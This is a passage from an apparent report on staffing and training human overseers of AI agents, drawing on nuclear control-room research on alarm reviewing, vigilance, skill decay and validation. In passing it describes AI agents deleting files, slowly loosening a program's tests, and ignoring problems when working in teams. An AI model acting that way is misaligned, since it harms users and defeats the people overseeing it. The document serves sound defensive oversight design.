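An overseer with ten agents is free for half the day but still has to leave an agent waiting more than a third of the time. This only delays the work if the agents pause while they wait, but if they carry on, the overseer needs fewer agents or a colleague to help.

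The formula also assumes that agents get into trouble independently. Ten agents that use the same model and tools may all fail at once when one tool breaks. Giving an overseer ten agents with similar tasks makes the work easier to follow but increases this risk. A planner could give each overseer similar agents and arrange for a colleague to take over half of them if they all fail at once.

### The American staffing rule and its exceptions

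The NRC published its minimum staffing rule in July 1983, after Three Mile Island, to ensure that enough licensed people were always on shift to handle an emergency. The rule sets the minimum number of licensed people on site, in the control room and at the controls. According to the NRC's *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023), the rule is a condition of every reactor operating licence issued under the traditional licensing system. One clause requires a licensed operator at the controls for each fuelled reactor.

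Under that clause, NuScale's design would need 12 people at the controls. In December 2020 the company instead proposed a minimum crew of three licensed operators, with no shift technical advisor, a role described below. It intended the plan to support requests for exemption from the 1983 rule. The NRC considered this design-specific approach to staffing consistent with a 2011 policy paper on plants with several small reactors.

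| Plants | Staffing | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plants licensed under the traditional system | Fixed minimum numbers, including one operator at the controls per fuelled reactor | Rule published in 1983 |
| NuScale plants with up to 12 reactors | Three licensed operators and no shift technical advisor | Plan submitted in 2020 |
| New plants that choose the licensing route called Part 53 | The numbers in each plant's approved staffing plan | Rule published in March 2026 |
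| Microreactors and others with similar risks | Covered by a separate licensing rule | Proposed in May 2026 |

eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* shows that Part 53 is in force. Under it, senior operators must supervise the other operators at any plant that relies on people to limit the harm from an accident. Other plants can use "generally licensed" operators, which reduces the need to license operators for a specific site, according to Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026).

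Older plants may get more freedom too. gHale (2026), in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, reports that in September the NRC proposed broadly revising its licensing and oversight rules to remove outdated requirements, and that the changes would also apply to existing plants.

The newer approach lets a company propose its own staffing numbers, but the company has to justify them. The NRC's *Advanced Reactor Operator Licensing* (2026) lists staffing validation, which tests whether the proposed crew can do the job, among the new regulatory issues. A company that runs AI agents could likewise start from its list of failures. It needs people on duty only for the failures that a person has time to stop, and it should be able to show that its team can stop them.

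### How many reviewers 1,000 flags a day require

The main part of a flag-review team's workload is easy to calculate. The AI monitor in the earlier example raised 1,009 flags a day, nine of them real. At three minutes each, reading them all takes about 50 hours. Suppose reviewers work eight-hour shifts and spend 60 percent of that time on flags and the rest on breaks, handovers, training and talking to colleagues.

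reviewers = (flags per day × minutes per flag) ÷ (60 × hours per shift × share of time on flags)

(1,009 × 3) ÷ (60 × 8 × 0.6) = 10.5, so the company needs 11 reviewers.

The next table changes one assumption at a time and rounds up to whole people.

| Change | Hours of work per day | Reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50 | 11 |
| A stricter monitor raises 108 flags a day | 5 | 2 |
| Twice as many flags | 101 | 22 |
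| Each flag takes five minutes | 84 | 18 |
| Reviewers spend 80% of their time on flags | 50 | 8 |
| Each real flag needs an hour of follow-up | 59 | 13 |

Reducing false flags lowers the number of staff needed far more than anything else in the table. In the earlier example, the team also caught more harm with the stricter monitor.

Staffing plans can easily leave out the follow-up work. After a reviewer stops an agent, somebody has to undo its changes, tell the people affected and record what happened. This resembles the cooling and stabilizing work that the small crews in the staffing experiment did less well. A team with too few people may stop an agent promptly but take weeks to tell the people the agent harmed.

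These numbers are for one shift. If the flags arrive evenly around the clock, each of three shifts will get about 336. One reviewer can handle 96 in a shift, so each shift needs four people, or 12 a day. If each person works 220 days a year, covering every day takes 20 employees.

### Leaving room for surges

Flags rarely arrive at a steady rate. Suppose the 11 reviewers work a single eight-hour shift and normally receive 126 flags an hour. Then an update to a shared tool disrupts the agents' work, and 400 flags arrive in an hour. The reviewers stop all other work and each read one flag every three minutes.

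| | 11 reviewers | 8 reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of time normally spent on flags | 60% | 80% |
| Flags they can read per hour at full stretch | 220 | 160 |
| Flags waiting after the surge | 180 | 240 |
| Time to clear them while normal flags keep arriving | About 2 hours | About 7 hours |

On an ordinary day, the team of eight looks more efficient. But after a surge it needs almost a whole shift to catch up, and someone reading at full capacity for seven hours is unlikely to read well. The larger team can catch up by using the time it normally spends on other things.

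Hiring enough people for the worst hour of the year would leave most of them idle at other times. A company can instead train engineers from other teams to help, but they need regular practice to be useful. It can also pause the agents that are filling the queue, since most of them can wait an hour with little harm. The company should decide in advance how long the queue may get before it pauses them.

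### A supervisor who does no reviewing

When 11 people are reading flags, nobody may notice that 60 of the flags have the same cause. A twelfth person, a supervisor who reads no flags, can watch the whole queue, move people where they are needed and call the owner of an agent that is causing trouble.

The best evidence for separating the roles is the high workload of supervisors who also worked as operators, although their crews still performed well. Part 53 applies the same principle to changes in the reactor core, such as loading fuel. At plants that rely on people to limit an accident, the senior operator who supervises this work must have no other duties during it.

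A team of two is too small for a full-time supervisor. The one who supervises can also read flags in quiet periods, stopping once the queue passes an agreed length. But when either person goes to lunch, the other has to do both jobs, so any task that requires two people needs at least three on duty.

### An adviser outside the queue

At Three Mile Island, the crew settled on a wrong explanation and then interpreted new evidence to fit it. Someone who arrives later and hasn't committed to that explanation is more likely to notice the mistake. Many American plants have such a person, the shift technical advisor, who contributes engineering knowledge and helps the crew assess an accident.

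NuScale argued that its plants didn't need a shift technical advisor because they had better control-room displays, relied less on operators and would have better-qualified supervisors. A paper to the NRC's commissioners describes this argument and the NRC staff's earlier support for keeping the role. The argument would be harder to make for AI agents. Their overseers aren't licensed, and many companies rely on those overseers because the agents aren't dependable on their own.

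In a company, the adviser could be an engineer who knows how the agents work and is not judged by how many flags the team clears. Reviewers would call the adviser when something didn't make sense, such as a series of harmless-looking flags from one agent. The adviser should look at the commands and changed files before hearing the reviewers' explanation, to avoid simply adopting it. The adviser can be on call if the harm would take hours to develop, but needs to sit with the team if it would take minutes.

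### Whether two readers are independent

Having a second person read each flag seems to greatly reduce misses. If each reader misses 20 percent of harmful flags and their misses are unrelated, the two together will miss only 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2).

But some flags are hard for every reader to catch. Suppose that out of 100 harmful flags, 80 are obvious and each reader catches 95 percent of them. The other 20 are subtle, and each reader catches only 20 percent. One reader still catches 80 of the 100, as before. A second reader will find most of the obvious ones the first missed, but few of the subtle ones.

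| Arrangement | Harmful flags caught out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| One reader | 80 |
| Two readers with unrelated misses | 96 |
| Two readers who find the same flags hard | 87 |
| The same two, but the second sees the first's verdict and agrees without reading in three cases out of four | 82 |

In the last arrangement, the company pays two people but gets little more oversight than one would provide. Hallbert and colleagues warn of this in control rooms, where people may rely on a colleague to do a task and never check that it was done. They add that members of a close team may hesitate to bring up information that contradicts the others.

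To get closer to the second row, readers should record their judgements separately, as the EU's AI Act requires when two people confirm a biometric match. They should also start from different evidence, as the supervisor and operators did at Beznau. One could read the agent's commands while the other examines the changed files. Using people from different backgrounds may also help, because two developers who learned from the same colleague will probably overlook the same things.

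A company can check how independent its readers are by giving two of them the same planted cases. If each reader misses 20 percent of the cases and both miss the same 13 percent, their mistakes overlap heavily, as in the third row.

Reading every flag twice would take the team from 11 reviewers to 22. Limiting the second reading to flags that the first reader dismissed would save almost no work, because readers dismiss nearly every flag. It makes more sense to choose flags for a second reading by how much harm the flagged action could do. If 50 flags a day involve payments, deletions or messages to outsiders, reading them twice adds two and a half hours of work a day, about half of one reviewer's load.

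### A named person with authority to stop the work

Adding people can make each of them feel less responsible. In November 2026, Srinivasan and colleagues reported a similar effect in AI agents, which checked less and ignored problems more often in a team than when working alone. Having the agents criticize each other's work did not reliably help, but naming one of them as safety lead did. This is only weak evidence about people, but naming a safety lead among human overseers would take little effort.

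Every flag should have one owner, whose name stays on it until they close it or hand it to someone who accepts it. A flag sent to a shared inbox has no owner, even if ten people can see it.

Someone also needs to be responsible for deciding to stop an agent, because stopping it may delay a release or annoy a customer. Part 53 assigns a comparable decision by rank. In an emergency, a plant may depart from its licence conditions if public safety immediately requires it and the rules offer no adequate alternative. At least a senior operator, or a generally licensed operator at plants that use them, must approve the departure first, so the crew doesn't have to find a manager.

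For AI agents, it is safer to make stopping easier than restarting. Any reviewer who is worried by a flag should be able to pause the agent without asking permission. Only the named person on duty should be able to restart it, and that person's own project should not be waiting for the result. A mistaken pause loses the company perhaps 20 minutes of the agent's work, whereas an agent that is deleting files may continue for those 20 minutes if the reviewer has to ask first.

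The arrangement fails if the named person is asleep or on a plane, so the rota needs a deputy for every hour that agents run. A paused agent should stay paused until the named person or the deputy responds.

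## Keeping overseers alert and skilled

A well-staffed team still misses harm if its members stop paying attention or no longer understand the work they are judging, and these two problems need different remedies.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could search for submarines before starting to miss them, so the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test. A pointer moved around a blank clock face, one small step each second. Twelve times every half hour it jumped two steps, and the person watching had to press a key. Mackworth reported in *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) that people missed about 15 percent of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three half hours.

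This fall in the detection of rare signals as a watch goes on is called the vigilance decrement. A double jump is easy to see for anyone paying attention, so poor eyesight doesn't explain the fall. Only about one movement in 150 was a double jump, not far from the one real flag in 112 in the earlier example. The National Academies count nuclear plant operation among the jobs that depend on vigilance.

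### Effort or monotony

One explanation for the decrement is that watching takes effort, and people use up their capacity for it faster than they recover it. If so, rest and clearer displays should help. Another is that monotony leads people to carry on without really paying attention, in which case they need more to do.

Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) compared two tasks to separate these explanations. In the standard task, people pressed a button when a rare signal appeared. In the other, which supporters of the monotony account had designed to encourage mindlessness, people pressed the button for every ordinary item and held back when the rare one appeared. Performance fell in both tasks, and people found both demanding and stressful. If their minds had simply withdrawn, they should have found the work easy.

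*Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* adds evidence for the effort account. People perform differently when they have to compare each item with one they remember than when they can see everything they need at once, and the differences fit a limited capacity. Ultrasound measurements link falling performance to changes in blood flow to the brain. People become less engaged and more distressed as they watch, especially when the task is hard.

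Monotony could still contribute to the decline, because keeping one's mind on something dull is itself tiring. In some laboratory experiments, people's hearts slowed as they watched, and they described boredom more than strain. Effort probably explains more of the decline when events come quickly and are hard to tell apart, which is closer to the work of reading flags all day. Monotony probably explains more when someone waits hours for anything to happen, which is closer to watching ten agents that rarely cause problems.

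### Watching gauges in a simulated control room

The gauge-watching task in the Florida experiments was much like Mackworth's. Hughes and colleagues gave each student four five-minute turns with a total of 240 changes to acknowledge, an average of one every five seconds. Eighteen former operators of commercial or naval reactors later did the same task on touchscreens, with the control panels restored to their full complexity.

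| | 152 students | 18 former operators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workload when watching gauges (0–100) | 38.8 | 37.6 |
| Workload when checking instruments | 34.3 | 23.7 |
| Workload when operating controls | 34.0 | 25.0 |
| Gauge changes missed | 28% with a mouse, 43% with a touchscreen | 44% in one role, 59% in the other |

Experience did little to make watching easier, and the former operators still missed changes. The difference between their two roles was not statistically significant. Some of the misses probably had little to do with attention, since students missed far more on a touchscreen than with a mouse, and a few taps may have landed beside the button.

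The former operators' workload ratings for watching may partly reflect its length, since it took almost 25 minutes and each of the other tasks took less than four and a half. When students gave a quick workload rating in the middle of each task, they rated checking highest, perhaps because the checks followed each other so fast.

Measurements of the former operators' brains fit both explanations of the decrement. During watching, oxygen levels at the front of the brain rose most, which suggests effort, but brain waves associated with alertness rose least, which suggests withdrawal. Blood flow speed, which is part of the evidence for the effort explanation, did not differ significantly between tasks.

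It is less clear whether accuracy fell over time. Reinerman-Jones, Matthews and Mercado (2016), in *Detection Tasks In Nuclear Power Plant Operation*, found that it fell within the five-minute steps, and that watching caused more distress than the other tasks. Hughes and colleagues, whose team included all three researchers, wrote that their task had too few trials to test for a decline. The two publications may also share participants, so they aren't independent evidence. A decline within five minutes is plausible when something changes every five seconds, but it needs confirming.

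*Comparing Operator Workload and Performance Between Digitized and Analog Simulated Environments* (Hughes, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2023) covers 48 former operators, apparently including the same 18. The other 30 used a full-scale simulator with physical panels. Watching was again the most demanding task overall, except for the second operator on the full-scale simulator, who had only one watching step out of 39. Former operators therefore had the same workload pattern as students. The researchers could not easily measure operators' performance on the physical panels, so they scored communication instead. These studies don't show whether former operators' accuracy also fell with time.

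### Supervising aircraft and waiting for something to do

Overseers of AI agents usually switch between several systems that mostly run on their own, as people do when they supervise unmanned aircraft. In *Vigilance and Automation Dependence in Operation of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2019), Wohleber, Matthews and colleagues had people supervise several simulated aircraft for two hours, with automation to help them interpret the aircraft's images. Although the work was varied and the workload light, accuracy fell over time on the harder of two surveillance tasks, especially when the automation was unreliable. People also relied on the automation less as time went on.

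In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013), Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues tested even quieter work. People supervised simulated vehicles for four hours and were needed only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They were distracted almost half the time. The best performer paid attention for most of the session. The second best was distracted for almost a third of it but kept looking back at the screen at regular intervals, and scored only 1 percent lower.

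Some distraction is acceptable if the overseer checks on the agent again before harm occurs. Checking every ten minutes is enough to stop an agent that is slowly loosening a program's tests, but not one that is deleting files.

### Why people miss rare targets

Even a fresh reviewer misses more harmful cases when those cases are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search cluttered pictures for a target, a simplified version of luggage screening. The volunteers missed 7 percent of targets when half the pictures contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

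Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added known cases to the normal workload of a breast-cancer screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in these cases, but 12 percent when they read the same cases in a set where half showed cancer.

People who seldom find anything tend to stop searching sooner and demand stronger evidence before they report a case. The second habit is reasonable if all that matters is being right as often as possible. In the standard mathematical model of detection, such a person should call a case harmful only if the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a harmful case as from a harmless one:

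β = (harmless cases ÷ harmful cases) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The earlier example had 1,000 false flags and nine real ones a day. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, β is about 111. The table applies the model to a reviewer who could correctly classify 84 percent of each kind of flag if half the flags were real.

| Share of flags that are real | Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Real flags recognized | False flags reported as harmful |
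| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | The same | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | The same | 46% | 2% |
| 0.9% | The same | 9% | 0.04% |
| 0.9% | 100 times as high | 83% | 15% |

The reviewer's ability is the same in every row. In the third row, the reviewer is almost always right but misses nine out of ten real flags. People in the experiments didn't adjust this far, but a company that judges reviewers by their overall accuracy encourages them to. In the last row, the reviewer treats a miss as 100 times as bad as a false report, and catches most real flags but also makes about 150 false reports a day. Someone needs time to look into those reports, or reviewers will soon learn not to make them.

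In the earlier example, 11 reviewers share nine real flags a day, so many of them finish a shift without seeing one. This is another reason to prefer the stricter monitor, which raises 108 flags, eight of them real. Its reviewers would read for about 40 minutes on average before seeing a real flag, instead of more than five and a half hours.

### Skills that fade without practice

Skill fades more slowly than alertness. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998), by Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, combined the results of 53 studies of people who had learned a skill and then stopped using it. They lost little of the skill in the first day. After more than a year without practice, the average person did worse than about 92 percent of people had done at the end of training. Mental skills faded more than physical ones.

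Airline pilots also retain some skills better than others. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with some of the automation turned off. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the aircraft well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognizing failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying also tended to do worse on these tasks.

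An overseer mostly needs the second group of skills. A developer who has stopped writing code may still type it fluently but be slow to see why a change is dangerous. There is less evidence from control rooms, and the National Academies list how operators retain and lose skills among the subjects that need research.

### What researchers have measured with AI

Mitchell and colleagues collect many warnings that AI wears down people's skills, but the kind of evidence behind them varies. Some of it is personal testimony, such as developers calling work with coding agents "stultifying" or saying they have to "babysit the outputs". These developers are reporting boredom, and they may be as good at finding mistakes as ever. Feeling distant from the code they review, as some developers do, is closer to lost skill, but they could be wrong about how much they have lost. People can also fail to notice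 a loss. In research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, users gave favourable ratings to conversations in which AI led them further from reality.

In one experiment that Mitchell and colleagues cite, people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker connectivity between areas of the brain. This finding is about brain activity, not skill, so it doesn't show whether those people had become worse at judging an essay.

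To measure a loss of skill, researchers have to compare how well people perform without AI before and after they have used it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) came close to this in Poland. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced a system that points out suspicious growths. The share in which doctors found at least one such growth fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent within months. The study was not randomized, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may have caused part of the fall.

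AI can also stop people from acquiring a skill. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers, mostly junior, complete tasks with a library they didn't know, and randomly chose who could use an AI assistant. Those with the assistant scored 50 percent on a test of the library afterwards, compared with 67 percent for the rest. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults, which is what an overseer has to do. This is strong evidence about a first encounter with new material, but it doesn't show how quickly an experienced developer loses skill.

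So nobody should assume that overseers of AI agents lose skill at any particular rate. But the findings justify spending some time on preventing skill loss, especially for people who are new to the work they oversee.

### Shorter watches and rotation

Mitchell and colleagues urge companies to rotate overseers, preserve their expertise and train them to recognize their own fatigue. The nuclear detection studies did not compare ways of doing any of this, so most of the evidence comes from other fields.

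Rotating people off monitoring has the longest track record as a way to keep them alert. In Mackworth's experiments, people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept performing close to their initial level. In the European Union, airport staff who screen cabin bags normally look at X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes, then do something else for at least 10.

Hughes and colleagues suggest dividing gauge-watching among the available control-room operators and avoiding several watching steps in a row. This is reasonable given their workload results, but they acknowledge that they don't know how many steps in a row are too many.

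There is also no known time limit for reading flags. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) warns that vigilance tasks differ so much that findings from one may not apply to another. About 20 minutes at a time is a reasonable starting point, and it need not reduce the time spent on flags. The reviewers in the earlier example spend 60 percent of their time on flags, or 36 minutes an hour. They could do this in two blocks of 18 minutes, each long enough for six flags, with 12 minutes of follow-up, discussion or rest after each block.

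Rotating overseers works well for reviewing flags because each flag is a separate case. It works less well for watching a long task, since each replacement has to learn what the agent has been doing. If overseers changed every 20 minutes, nobody would understand the task, so it is better to change over when the agent reaches a milestone and to have the two overseers overlap.

### Giving the watcher something to do

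Some of the former operators in the gauge experiment stayed involved by telling the supervisor, about once a minute and without being asked, what the gauge read and which way it was moving. Hughes and colleagues thought that operators with more experience, or more recent experience, were more likely to do this, but did not test whether the reports led to fewer misses.

An overseer of AI agents could do something similar by writing down every ten minutes what each agent has finished and what they expect it to do next. A wrong prediction would mean that either the agent had changed course or the overseer had lost track. Regular checks may work even for someone who is otherwise distracted, as they seem to have for the second-best performer in Cummings and colleagues' study, though one person's success is weak evidence.

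If attention is limited, extra work could also make things worse. The added task should therefore use the same information as monitoring does. Predicting an agent's next step, unlike answering email, requires the overseer to look at the agent. Overseers should probably drop the notes when many flags arrive, because they already have enough to do.

### Doing some of the work by hand

To keep a licence active, an American nuclear operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role every three months. Someone who falls short must spend at least 40 hours on shift under another operator's direction before returning to the role alone. These rules are minimums, and they don't show how much practice is enough.

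For an overseer of AI agents, the same amount would be about half a day a week. The pilot study suggests spending that time on judgement rather than routine work. A developer could find the cause of a fault before letting an agent look for it, or design a change and then compare it with the agent's design. Writing simple code by hand would mostly preserve the skills that last longest without practice.

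The work should also be real. Half a day a week is about a tenth of a person's time, and a manager under pressure will be tempted to give that work back to the agents. A team can guard against this by reserving certain parts of a program for people, ideally the parts where an agent's mistake would do the most harm.

### Practising emergencies

Accidents are too rare for reactor operators to learn to handle them on ordinary shifts. American operators therefore take a simulator-based operating test every year, and plants typically schedule training every few weeks.

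The Florida experiments offer some evidence that practice on the exact task matters more than general experience. The student employees who played the second operator had each completed 30 sessions on the simulator. They performed better than the former operators and reported the lowest workload. The one former operator who came from the plant on which the simulator was based did as well as the student employees. The comparison covers only simple tasks that follow written steps, so it doesn't show who would diagnose an accident better.

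Habits learned on one system can cause mistakes on another. Former operators who had worked on other types of reactor had the most difficulty, and confused which colour or switch position meant "open". Overseers of AI agents may have similar trouble when a new version of an agent behaves differently or a supplier redesigns the screen. They should practise after every such change, as well as on a fixed schedule.

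A company can build exercises from its own records. The overseer sees a real incident up to the last moment when someone could have prevented the harm, then has to decide what to do in the time that was available. The false police tip would make a good exercise because nothing on the screen looked like an attack. Exercises should include some harmless sessions that look suspicious, or overseers will learn to stop the agent every time.

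### Adding known harmful cases

Planting harmful cases among the real ones flagged for review is meant to keep reviewers alert by making harmful cases less rare. It also measures how many of them reviewers catch. Airports do this by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

Laboratory results support the idea. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues found that rare targets remained hard to find under several conditions. After a short burst of practice with common targets and immediate feedback, people missed fewer targets when these became rare again, but they also raised more false alarms.

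To raise the harmful share of its 1,009 daily flags to 10 percent, a company would have to plant 102 harmful cases. At three minutes each, they would take about five hours to review, and the team would need a twelfth reviewer. Each of the 11 reviewers could instead start the day with ten practice cases, half of them harmful, and see the answer immediately after each one. This would take about the same time, five and a half hours across the team. With the stricter monitor, planting three cases a day would bring the harmful share to roughly 10 percent.

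Planted cases have to resemble real ones in both variety and format. If every planted case is a deleted database, reviewers will get better at spotting deleted databases but may overlook a suspicious payment. Reviewers who can recognize planted cases by their format will look for the format instead of the harm. Someone also has to withdraw each planted case as soon as a reviewer reports it, before a colleague pauses a real agent or phones a customer about damage that never happened.

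## Testing the arrangement before and during use

Most of the evidence on alarms, displays, staffing and alertness comes from experiments that changed one or two things at a time. Parts that work well separately can fail together, such as when a clear alarm reaches an operator who is busy. The nuclear industry therefore tests a finished control room as a whole before a plant relies on it. A company can test its oversight of AI agents in much the same way.

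### Validating a whole control room

The NRC calls this final test integrated system validation. It uses performance to check whether the hardware, software and people together meet their requirements and support safe operation. Five experts ranked it first among 11 topics on which regulators needed guidance, according to the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (OECD NEA, 2021).

Crews like those who will run the plant work through realistic events in a simulator, and testers compare the results with pass criteria they set beforehand. For example, every crew might have to isolate a leaking steam generator within 30 minutes. If the testers chose the limit afterwards, they could set it above the slowest crew's time.

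Pedro Trueba Alonso of the Spanish engineering company Tecnatom describes how to validate a control room in practice in OECD NEA's *Human Factors Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2017). He says the scenarios should include the human actions that contribute most to the risk of core damage. Observers should know in advance what will go wrong and what the crew ought to do. Straight after each scenario, they write a log of who did what, when, and on what information. Alonso also warns against validating only changes to safety systems, because other changes can alter operators' tasks.

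Some scenarios should mislead the crew. In one that Hallbert and colleagues used for their staffing experiment, reactor coolant leaks and fills an instrument room with steam. The damp makes an instrument falsely indicate low water in a steam generator, which starts an unneeded emergency pump. The crew has to work out that a leak elsewhere caused this. O'Hara and Wachtel, in *Validating Cognitive Support for Operators of Complex Human-Machine Systems*, explain that designers plan for the most likely and most serious failures. A validation that used only those failures would mostly test the designers' plans and show little about how a crew copes with a surprise.

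In its review process, the NRC also expects plants to keep monitoring operators' performance after start-up, since later changes to equipment, procedures or training can mean the validation results no longer apply.

### What counts as reasonable confidence

No set of scenarios covers every accident, so validation can give only reasonable confidence that a control room is safe. At a 2015 workshop, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency asked specialists how to reach that confidence and whether it makes sense to draw statistical conclusions from the small number of crews tested.

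*Integrated System Validation*, a method that O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues wrote for the NRC, sets four conditions for drawing a conclusion from a simulator test. The simulator must represent the real system, the measures must represent the performance that matters, and the test design and the statistics must both support the conclusion. Even a test with a hundred crews would prove little if the simulator behaved differently from the plant.

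Alonso points out that the final validation comes so late that serious problems found then are hard to fix, and wants partial tests to settle the details earlier. Idaho National Laboratory likewise recommends testing throughout the design process. Early tests can't show how unfinished parts will work together, so the final validation is still needed. A company could try its flag screen on recorded sessions first, then test the whole team with the AI monitor running.

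### What to measure

| Measure | What it shows | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task completion and time | Whether people prevented the harm, and how quickly | Doesn't show whether they understood the fault or were lucky |
| Expert ratings | How well they diagnosed, decided and worked together | Observers may disagree, or favour the new design |
| Workload ratings | Whether the job is sustainable | A low rating can mean a good design or an inattentive person |
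| Freeze-and-ask questions | What people know at a given moment | Interrupts the work |

Hallbert and colleagues had crews rated from 1 to 10 on how they reached a solution, their control of the plant, their communication and their confidence. For teamwork, the rating form described the behaviour that earned scores of 1, 4 and 7. A crew scored 1 for communication if it failed to communicate or passed on misleading information. Descriptions like these help different observers give the same score for the same behaviour.

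The NASA questionnaire is probably enough for most companies to measure workload. Hughes, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 3*, reanalysed four experiments and found that the questionnaire was sensitive to changes in workload and agreed with some of the brain and heart measures. Heart measurements were harder to interpret, especially when people talked or moved around.

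### The Situation Awareness Control Room Inventory

The staffing experiment measured situation awareness with the Situation Awareness Control Room Inventory, a freeze-and-ask method developed at Halden. It works as follows:

1. The researchers freeze the simulator, and the operators turn away from the screens. They may not discuss the questions.
2. A program draws 18 questions from a list of 35 plant measurements, half from the reactor side and half from the turbine side. Some have nothing to do with the fault, so the questions don't give it away.
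3. Six questions ask how a measurement has changed over the past three minutes, six how it compares with normal, and six how it will change over the next three minutes.
4. The operator answers "increase", "same" or "decrease", and guesses if necessary. Where the plant has several copies of something, such as steam generators, the operator also says whether one or more than one has changed.
5. The researchers compare the answers with the simulator's log.

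| | The measurement changed | The measurement stayed the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator reports a change | Hit | False alarm |
| Operator reports no change | Miss | Correct acceptance |

An operator who notices a change but gets its direction wrong scores a miss. Reporting a change in several steam generators when only one has changed counts as a false alarm.

Two numbers summarize the answers. Sensitivity, written A′, shows how well the operator tells changes from stability. Perfect answers score 1 and guessing scores about 0.5:

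A′ = 1 − 0.25 × (false-alarm rate ÷ hit rate + miss rate ÷ correct-acceptance rate)

Response bias shows whether the operator reports too many changes or too few. The inventory's formula for it simplifies to:

bias = (hits + false alarms) ÷ (hits + misses)

A value of 1 means no bias, and a lower value means that the operator underestimates how much is changing.

Suppose 8 of the 18 measurements changed and 10 did not. Operator A has 6 hits, 2 misses, 2 false alarms and 8 correct acceptances. The hit rate is 6/8 = 0.75, the miss rate is 2/8 = 0.25, the false-alarm rate is 2/10 = 0.2 and the correct-acceptance rate is 8/10 = 0.8.

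- A′ = 1 − 0.25 × (0.2 ÷ 0.75 + 0.25 ÷ 0.8) = 0.86
- Bias = (6 + 2) ÷ (6 + 2) = 1

| | Operator A | Operator B | Operator C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hits out of 8 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| False alarms out of 10 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Correct answers out of 18 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Sensitivity (A′) | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Bias | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

All three overseers gave the same number of correct answers and had similar sensitivity, but B missed half the changes and C missed none. If misses do the most harm, C is the best overseer. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes this case for people who work with AI advice and argues for measuring sensitivity and bias separately. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also treats monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task.

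For people who check AI work, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses a more common measure of sensitivity, d′:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The formula gives no finite result when someone has no false alarms or no misses, which happens often in short tests. The usual correction adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total, so operator B's 0 out of 10 becomes 0.5 out of 11.

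An operator can know the readings without understanding them, and an average score over 18 questions could hide the one mistake that matters. At Three Mile Island, Frederick and Faust would have scored a hit for the rising water level in the pressurizer, the reading that misled them. They would probably have been wrong on the inventory's question about the margin before boiling interferes with cooling of the fuel.

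Freezing the simulator is also unrealistic. Alonso accepts it in research but wants licensing tests to run without interruptions. A company overseeing AI agents can use both kinds of test. In an exercise, it can pause the agents, hide the screens and ask the human overseers which agents have had a request refused, which have changed more files than expected, and what each will do next. It can then check their answers against the logs.

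### Who can stand in for experts

The NRC's test facility in Florida often uses students in place of licensed operators. Under a principle called "equal but different," researchers simplify the task until it puts about as much mental load on a student as the real task puts on an operator.

Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2022), in *Novices as Models of Expert Operators*, checked whether this had worked by comparing 71 students with 18 experienced operators on the same touchscreen simulator and 30 operators on physical panels. On the touchscreens, about six in ten of each group rated their overall workload as low, and the groups did not differ significantly in their average scores on the NASA questionnaire or in the brain and heart measures. On a second questionnaire, though, the touchscreen operators reported significantly less of three specific mental demands, including judging positions and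 quantities. The operators with physical panels gave a different pattern of ratings, so the equipment may have mattered more than the expertise.

The similar workload is weaker evidence than it seems, because a comparison with only 18 operators could have missed a moderate difference. The researchers had also adjusted the task to make the workload similar, and they did not compare the groups' accuracy or their ability to diagnose a fault. Students can therefore help find a tiring screen or a confusing control, but testing with them can't show whether a qualified crew would understand an accident.

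A company should also test stand-ins at busy times. In the pipeline studies that Chemical Processing describes, professionals were as fast as students at low alarm rates but twice as fast at high ones.

For AI agents, the relevant expertise is in the work being checked, and frequent use of agents is a poor substitute for it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent that sometimes made hidden mistakes. Beginners in the programming language fixed 17 percent of the mistakes, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no significant difference.

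### What six or eight crews can show

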